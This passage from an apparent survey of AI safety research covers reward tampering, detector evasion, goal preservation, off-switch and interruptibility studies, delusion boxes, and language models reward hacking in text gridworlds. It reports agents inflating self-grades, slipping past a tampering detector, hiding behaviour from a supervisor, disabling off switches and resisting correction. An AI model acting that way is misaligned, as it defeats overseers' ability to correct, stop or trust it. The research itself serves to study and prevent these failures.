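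Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic in Selfgrade but still had an accuracy of 0.75. Africa and Ting take this to suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and wireheading as additive sources of reward. In Selfgrade, however, a correct answer adds nothing to the reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do some arithmetic and training did not discourage correct answers. Llama's poor summaries may be a side effect of the training method, which used the same reward to reinforce both the answer and the grade. If the model wrote a bad summary and gave it a high grade, it became more likely to write that kind of summary again.

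The experiment used only two small models, and the wireheading action was to write a number the prompt had asked for. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough, because a model that understands how people use its grades could inflate them to influence whether its developers deploy it.

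### Rewards made of movable blocks

In most simulated environments, reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulation can affect, so tampering is impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. A feedback provider, which stands in for a human or automated supervisor, writes each reward to a register, which is a physical object in the simulated world. The agent learns from whatever value it reads from the register.

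The main type of register has two blocks, a base and an offset block, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. The simulator writes a value by placing the offset block at that distance from the base's original position, but reads it by measuring the offset block's distance from the base's current position. Suppose the base starts at 0 and the feedback provider writes a 1, putting the offset block at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 5, it receives 5 once before the next write puts the block back. If the agent drags the base to −20 instead, every later reading is 20 too high.

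Experimenters can measure tampering by comparing the value the provider wrote with the value the agent read. This comparison doesn't show why the values differ, since the agent might have knocked into a block while exploring. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline and measuring how well it does the real task. The experimenters can use the true reward for this evaluation, but the agent never sees it.

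In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks the door to another room, which contains a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed values differed by more than 10 at any point.

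They trained one agent on true rewards through an ordinary secure channel. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its tampering rate of 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Its average true return, the total of its true rewards in an episode, was 14.8.

A standard agent that received its rewards through the register tampered in 78% of episodes, a rate that varied by 20% across three training runs. Its average true return was 1.0. The standard agents' observed returns were roughly 300 times as large as returns in the secure setup. The agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried to new places. Learning found this tampering action even though it took more than writing down a number. The action was still fairly easy to find, because the blocks were in the room and moving them could change the reward far more than collecting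 apples could.

Kumar and colleagues expect agents to find tampering more easily when a single action, such as an instruction that sets off a long series of smaller actions, can have a large effect. The risk is also higher when the task closely involves the source of the reward. An agent that moves boxes can more easily avoid influencing its supervisor than one that must talk to the supervisor to do its job.

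In one hypothetical case, an AI runs most of a trading firm and aims to raise net profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, and the AI finds subtle changes to the profit calculation that make it overstate profit. The firm could discover this by selling its assets, for example if it thought they were worth $1 million but could get only $10. But regularly selling everything to check would be expensive, so the firm might lose a lot of money before it noticed.

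### Penalising the tampering that a detector catches

An obvious remedy is to detect tampering and take away reward for it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They tested it on a standard agent whose episodes weren't in the training data, and it detected every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability went above 0.5.

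The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent without a detector, and had an average true return of only 1.2. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector strongly enough to end the episode. It also took longer than the standard agent to learn to tamper, so designers who checked only early in training might conclude that the detector had solved the problem.

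The detector worked better when the agent had no incentive to get around it. Adding the detector to the agent with a secure reward channel reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Another approach is to change what the feedback measures. In approval-based learning, an overseer scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected score.

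This alone reduced tampering, though not to the accidental rate. In Unlock Door, agents that learned from approval in the ordinary way tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. They had no incentive to cross the room to a register, because walking there wouldn't raise the next score. But when collecting apples brought them next to one, they picked it up or threw it, because that single action would raise the next score.

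Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval removes the connection between taking a tampering action and receiving a higher score for it. At each step, the agent draws two actions, a and k, independently from its policy. It carries out a and asks the overseer to score k. Training then makes k more or less likely, depending on the score. If a was a tampering action, the score for k will be wrong, but k could be any action available to the agent.

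In a simple example, an agent can take a good action, with a true approval of 1, or a corrupting action, with a true approval of 0. The corrupting action also adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. An ordinary approval agent gets 1 for the good action and 10 for the corrupting one, so it learns to corrupt its feedback.

Now suppose a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just added 10 to the score, so scores are 5 too high on average. It receives an average score of 6 when it asks about the good action and 5 when it asks about the corrupting one. If it takes the corrupting action 90% of the time, these averages rise to 10 and 9. The good action's average is always higher by 1, which is the true difference.

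The same reasoning gives a general proof for policy gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's parameters to make actions with high scores more likely. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of action k in state s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds to the score. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

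We can separate c from the gradient in the last term because c depends on the action the agent took, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The average of ∇log π(k | s) is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The last term therefore averages to zero, leaving the update that the agent would have received from correct feedback. Tampering adds noise to training but gives the agent no reason to tamper more.

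Sampling the two actions separately isn't enough for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When the estimates favour the corrupting action, the agent is more likely both to take it and to ask about it. Over training, the agent therefore tends to receive inflated scores when it asks about the corrupting action, although asking doesn't cause them. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent was less likely to ask about.

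They tested the correction in 100 runs of the two-action example. The agent favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval.

The results in Unlock Door followed the same pattern:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
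| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with a secure channel and did almost as well at the task. The overseer's scores weren't designed to discourage tampering, so the low rate wasn't due to the overseer recognising it.

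In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while the approval agents, with or without decoupling, all tampered in 1% to 3%. Uesato and colleagues had trained the overseer for this task to disapprove of tampering, which may have been enough to prevent it.

Agents can also learn by copying actions that a demonstrator shows them through the register. Kumar and colleagues report that such an agent collected apples and ignored the blocks. But Uesato and colleagues found that an agent trained this way earned roughly half the return it earned with secure feedback, probably because random movements often disturbed the register and the agent then copied the wrong actions for the rest of the episode.

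### What decoupled approval depends on

These 2020 experiments gave the agents a very good overseer, a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards and could score any action at any time. A person in its place would have to judge actions the agent never took and imagine what would have followed. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise directly.

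The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent could ask about. This may be roughly true of a button that raises all scores, but Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which specifically raise their own scores. For example, an agent might persuade its overseer that persuading overseers is good.

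Suppose that in the two-action example, the corrupting action added 10 to the score only when the agent asked about that same action. An agent that took each action half the time would receive an average score of 5 when it asked about the corrupting action and 1 when it asked about the good one. Decoupled training would then teach it to tamper. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their method might still work if the agent initially took such actions rarely. If it took the corrupting action only 5% of the time, the average score for that action would be 0.5, still below the good action's 1.

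## Protecting the present goal and avoiding correction

Whether a rational agent would change its own reward parameters depends on which reward function it uses to judge the future. The tampering agent in the gridworld judged each future step by whatever function would be in force at that step, so it gained by changing the function. An agent that judges the future by its present function won't do this. If it is trying to gather rocks, it has no reason to turn itself into an agent that gathers diamonds as well, but it may resist correction.

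### Scoring the future with the present reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem. In 2007 he described Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. He proposed that such an agent simulate where each plan would lead and score the simulated states with the reward function it has now. At time k, a standard agent chooses its plan to maximise

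R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

while Schmidhuber's agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

In the gridworld, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, Schmidhuber's agent leaves the diamond tile alone because, by that function, collecting only the rocks is worth 2 per step and collecting everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1.

The agent's goal can still change because the user may correct the reward function partway through. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while, then remove them to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent, and they distinguish agents that account for it when planning from agents that don't.

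### Two ways to plan for a change of goal

Suppose the agent predicts how a new reward function would change its later actions. If it visits the user, it will go on to collect the diamond, which its present function scores as −1 per step. If it walks around the user, it will collect both rocks and score 2. It therefore avoids the user. In the causal influence diagram, this incentive follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The agent's first action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action and so the state that its present function will score.

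Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will try to preserve their goals, so that their later actions keep serving those goals, and that they will also protect themselves. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) quotes his warning that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off". The claim that most goals lead to such behaviour is open to dispute. Clark reports that Gallow studied what agents with randomly selected desires would choose, and found a bias toward preserving those desires but none toward survival.

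The other kind of agent plans as if it would keep its present reward function and control all its later actions. The direct route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. The agent expects to collect two rocks whether or not it visits the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. When it reaches the tile, the user corrects the reward function. The agent then plans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond.

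| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each step by the function then in force | Flips a parameter, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges by its present function, allows for later changes of goal | Avoids the user, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges by its present function, ignores later changes of goal | Accepts the correction, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

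The agent that protects its goal does worse by the designers' standard than the one that rewrites it, because the goal it protects is wrong. Protecting the initial reward function would have been useful if that function had been right. Suppose the shortest route to the diamond crossed the tile that reverses the diamond parameter. An agent that ignored later changes to its goal would cross the tile and then start avoiding diamonds, whereas an agent that took them into account would go around it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between these two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

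### Three assumptions about the reward function

An agent that allows for later changes has no incentive on its reward function except to preserve it, provided that three assumptions hold:

- **The function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read it. An agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, if their help would serve its present goal.
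- **The function is uninformative.** The agent learns nothing from it about how the world works. This fails if the user's reaction to a changed function would tell the agent something useful, since the agent might then change it to see what happens.
- **The function is state-based.** It scores the state of the world and takes no account of which reward function the agent will have by then. Suppose the designers added a bonus of 5 for every step at which the function in force returned 3 before the bonus. Even by its present function, the agent would do better to flip the diamond parameter and collect everything, for a score of 1 + 5 = 6.

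Under the first and third assumptions alone, an agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function. It plans as though it would never see a later version, so it doesn't expect to learn anything from one. Both agents may still tamper with their inputs, because a present reward function can be applied to a false picture of the world.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

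*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinctions in an earlier, more general model. At every step, the agent picks both an action in the world and the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. Utility lies between 0 and 1 per step, and for a reinforcement learning agent it is the latest reward. In the paper's example, a chess program that submits its moves as text discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

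"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three agents. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have after modifying itself.

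For example, suppose that utility is at most 1 per move and that each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the highest possible total is 10. Suppose also that the original utility function assigns a total of 6 to good chess and 1 to careless play, and that a program with a utility of 1 for every move would play carelessly.

| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of typing the command |
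|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might type the command by accident or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent refuses, and Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy it adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies. This guarantee is stronger because the designers don't control which of several equally good policies the agent will follow. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

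The model rests on the generous assumptions that agents can make any modification at any time and that a realistic agent knows what each modification would do.

A realistic agent is also only as good as its first utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will have an incentive to stop that learning. It may also switch off its own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

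### Interrupting an agent while it learns

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses Soares and colleagues' definition of a "corrigible" system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. If an interruption lowers an agent's reward and the agent's actions affect whether the interruption happens, the agent may have an incentive to control whether it is interrupted. This kind of resistance need not involve the reward function.

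An agent can learn to avoid correction even when its reward function is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns more reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although the designers still want it to fetch boxes.

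Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. If π is the policy the agent has learned and π_INT is the one that people impose, the agent in state s follows

θ I(s) π_INT + (1 − θ I(s)) π.

Here I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is a cap on how often an interruption takes effect. The cap has to start below 1, because an agent that people always interrupted in some situation could never learn what to do there. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while the agent still learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. This must hold whatever the interruptions make it do.

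Some common learning algorithms already learn to avoid interruption. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, reward counts half as much with each step of delay. The agent can stay at one location for a reward of 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to another for 1 per step, worth 2. At the second location, people interrupt it at least half the time and force it to take an action that earns nothing. Moving is then worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays where it is.

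Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value toward

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action).

A Q-learning agent values moving at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, however often people interrupt it, because its formula always assumes that the best action comes next. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, including any action people force on it, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its calculation instead uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. They also show how to make a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, so great intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

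Such an agent doesn't take future interruptions into account, which is sometimes a drawback. If people switch a robot off every night at two, they want it to put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions like this as an open problem.

### Algorithms that work around their overseers

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent will disable its off switch. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, for up to 100 steps. A tile on the direct route serves as the off switch, with a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can remove this risk by taking a detour to press a button. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 20, the direct route is worth ½ × 40 + ½ × (−100) = −30 on average, while the detour is worth 30. The designers still want the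 agent to ignore the button.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained four algorithms on this test and two others. They call Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa "virtual Sarsa" and the ordinary version "empirical Sarsa". The fourth algorithm, evolution strategies, tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

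In their second test, also from Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. It gets a small reward for drinking, but afterwards many of its actions are random. In the third, which Langlois and Everitt designed, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulated task, acting honestly earns 0, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1. In the real task, the same behaviors earn 2 and 3. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

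| Algorithm | Heads for the off-switch button | Drinks the whisky | What it does under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would exploit the simulation, gets −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits it for 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Would be honest in the simulation, exploits the real task for 3 |

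Q-learning and virtual Sarsa act as if nothing would ever override their actions. This stops them from disabling the off switch but also leads them to drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides and avoids situations where they happen, but ignores the effect of an override on the action it is choosing now. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that hid its behaviour from the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward function.

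How an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether the quantity it estimates or maximises includes their effect. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference lies between off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

These results come from tiny worlds in which the algorithms could store a separate value for every action in every state. They also depend on how the designers record an interruption. An algorithm can ignore an override of its action, but if the designers treat the interruption as an ordinary event in the world, Q-learning will learn to avoid it like any other loss.

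### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to interruption has no reason to keep its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for such a reason. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is off, the utility is 0.

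Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

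Waiting is better than acting as long as the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. At an error rate of 0.1, for example, waiting is worth 0.5. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to bypass them.

The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would wait only for a person who erred less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the person's utility gains nothing by waiting, and it will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. This is sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler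 tries to switch it off.

A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the paper's model of an imperfect person, the probability of allowing an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 1, the person is wrong about 27% of the time when the stakes are ±1, but only about 5% of the time when they are ±3. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then what it gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

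σ² × (average rate at which the chance of permission rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second is what the robot would lose if those decisions were unrelated to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

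Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't make a robot safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible. The authors also assume that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

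### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot compares waiting with acting by its own beliefs, and those beliefs start from a model that the designers wrote. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in this model can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the general setting of the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is.)

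Suppose the action above is harmful 40% of the time, but the chance is 2% in the designers' model. With a person who errs 10% of the time, the robot calculates that waiting is worth 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 and acting is worth 0.96, so it bypasses the person. In fact, waiting is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 0.2. The designers' mistake leads the robot to disable the off switch, which is most useful when the designers have made a mistake.

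Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and advise designers to represent its uncertainty accurately. Carey thinks this asks too much of designers, who would have to get an entire prior distribution or reward model right. He would prefer systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working as intended. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of building such systems.

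Even a correct model may leave an assistant unsure of a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses assistants that infer this goal from the person's actions. If an action is optimal for two goals, seeing even a perfectly rational person take it can't make the assistant certain which goal they have. Suppose the action is the only optimal one for goal A and one of two optimal actions for goal B. An assistant that starts at even odds, and assumes that people choose at random among optimal actions, will raise its belief in goal A only to 2/3.

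One possible response to these problems is to build robots that always obey, but Milli and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that such a robot can never do better than the person giving the orders. A robot that infers what the person wants from their orders can do better by disobeying the mistaken ones, provided that its model of what the person wants is right. Their results on wrong models also bear on Carey's objection. If the model leaves out features that the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and blind obedience may be better. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still does better than a blindly obedient one.

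One proposal lets a robot notice when its model of a person's preferences leaves something out. If the robot estimates those preferences by finding which ones best explain the person's orders, it should nearly always obey the first order. A robot that is about to disobey a first order has evidence that its model is missing something, and can switch to obeying.

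## Controlling one's own observations

An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function can still change the observations that function receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by imagining a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At every step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box. The box applies the program to the world's observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs anything. The rest of the world can't read this program. The box stands for any means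 by which a capable agent might control its own inputs.

The agents in this model are idealised planners. Each considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives each program a prior probability, and discards those that its observations contradict. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but the model shows what a perfect planner would do. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

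| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Yes, to output a reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal as reached, the sooner the better | Yes, to output those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Yes, to output something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently |

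The reward-seeking agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the reward per step that it expects from honest work if the box does exist. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box is there and at least 0 if it isn't, so it can expect at least P. If it works honestly, it gets r if the box is there and at most 1 if it isn't, so it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever

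P > P × r + 1 − P, which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With r = 0.9, it rises to about 0.91, and with r = 1 the agent gains nothing from the box.

This threshold is an upper limit, because the calculation compares the worst case for the box with the best case for honest work. If honest work yielded a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box existed, the agent would do better to use the box once P exceeded 0.5. It might use the box at an even lower P if it could try it for one step and go back to work if nothing happened.

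The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence that the box exists before it will use it. It gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose that faking these observations takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten. Faking is then worth 1/8 if the box exists, and reaching the goal is worth 1/1024. The agent will use the box once P, the probability that it exists, exceeds 1/128, or just under 1%.

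A prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns how its world works, and more of them in a complicated world. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the world contains a delusion box than learning how the rest of the world works. Once the agent believes the box exists, it can program the box to output a predictable sequence and never make another mistake.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this. Suppose it is considering eight equally likely worlds, each with a box. An informative observation of the real world might cut the eight to four, and another might cut them to two. But the output of a program the agent wrote would be the same in all eight worlds, so it would rule out none of them.

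Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as intended. It keeps seeking information about the real world, but its utility function doesn't include any task a person might want done, and gathering information can itself be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences.

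### When using the box depends on staying alive

In the setup so far, nothing can happen to an agent while it uses the box. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's program in the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its program is still the original, and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as a survival agent.

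As long as its program is intact, the reward-seeking agent can set its reward to 1 at every step. If something replaces the program, the reward drops below 1. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 only at the steps where its original program survives, and at all of them, so the reward-seeking and survival-seeking agents maximise the same quantity.

The argument depends on restrictive conditions. The agent's program can change into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. If a damaged agent left the box set to 1, the reward would continue after the original program was gone and would no longer track survival. The agent's observations must also have room for both the false reward and all the information from the environment, so that the agent can still see threats coming. The argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment.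 Ring and Orseau think it reasonable that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way, but they offer "arguments" for their "statements" and don't claim to have proved theorems.

A survival agent need not be aggressive. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the agent suspects that an action would delete its program for one step. Once its suspicion is strong enough, it never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless. In other worlds, protecting the program could affect everyone else. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use its box, and that it could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

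A reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged, but a prediction-seeking agent has to replace the whole observation, so it can't see danger. It needs information about the world to survive longer, but gathering that information means making prediction errors.

### Input tampering and turning the camera

Real agents have no delusion box, but many can affect their sensors or what is in front of them. Everitt and colleagues describe the observation at time t as

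Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ),

where Sₜ contains the features of the world that matter to the task, and Θᴼₜ describes how those features show up in the observation. For a cleaning robot, Sₜ might include the dirt on the floor, and Θᴼₜ the direction of the camera and anything stuck to its lens. In these terms, input tampering means moving Θᴼₜ outside its intended range, which a photograph over the lens does and turning the camera doesn't.

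In a third version of Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one tile adds a fake diamond to its view, and another tile adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, so Everitt and colleagues compare them to pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In the causal influence diagram, the incentive to do this follows the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

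Collecting the shiny rocks described earlier was only gaming the reward function, because the camera showed the rocks accurately. With a fake diamond, the function correctly counts the diamonds in the camera's picture, but the picture is false.

The definition refers to features that matter to the task because a definition based on the full state of the world would not reveal the problem. When someone holds a photograph up to a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the connection between the dirt on the floor and the picture changes. Designers also find this connection harder to test than the reward function. They can give the function any picture and check its score, but they can't easily put the world into every possible state to see what picture the camera would take.

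### Sharing a sensor with the reward function

If an agent and its reward function use the same camera, falsifying the picture also falsifies the agent's own view. The agent may need an accurate view to earn reward later, which gives it a reason to keep the camera accurate. In the diagram, the observation affects the present reward directly and later rewards through the agent's next action.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step for cleaning and can clean for 100 steps, for a total of 50. If it covers its camera lens with a photograph, it gets 1 per step, but it can no longer find its charger and its battery runs out after 30 steps. Its total is then only 30, so cleaning is the better choice. If the reward function used a separate camera, the robot could cover that one, still find its charger, and get 100.

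The protection disappears if the robot remembers the way to the charger, or if it never has to do anything after covering the lens. It also fails for an agent that can change its reward without losing the rest of its observation, such as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent.

### Tomatoes under a bucket

Leike and colleagues included a test of this kind in their 2017 set of gridworlds. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for the number of tomatoes that appear watered. One cell contains a bucket that covers the agent's head while it is there, making every tomato look watered. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

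Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to falsify their observations, collecting a high observed reward while scoring badly on the hidden measure. The agent receives the same falsified observations as the reward function, but it no longer needs accurate ones because it can collect the maximum observed reward by staying where it is.

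One might object that the test is unfair. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes. An agent that stepped out of the bucket would see dry plants, but the reward gives it no reason to count that against the bucket. Leike and colleagues accept that the algorithms weren't designed to handle such problems. They made the test this way because designers will sometimes specify rewards wrongly, and they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective.

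Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the same gridworlds to text and tested four language models on them without further training. At each step, a model received the grid as characters, its last four observations and actions, and a list of allowed moves. The prompt did not describe the task or the reward, partly so that models wouldn't recognise a published test and imitate safe behaviour. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

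| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

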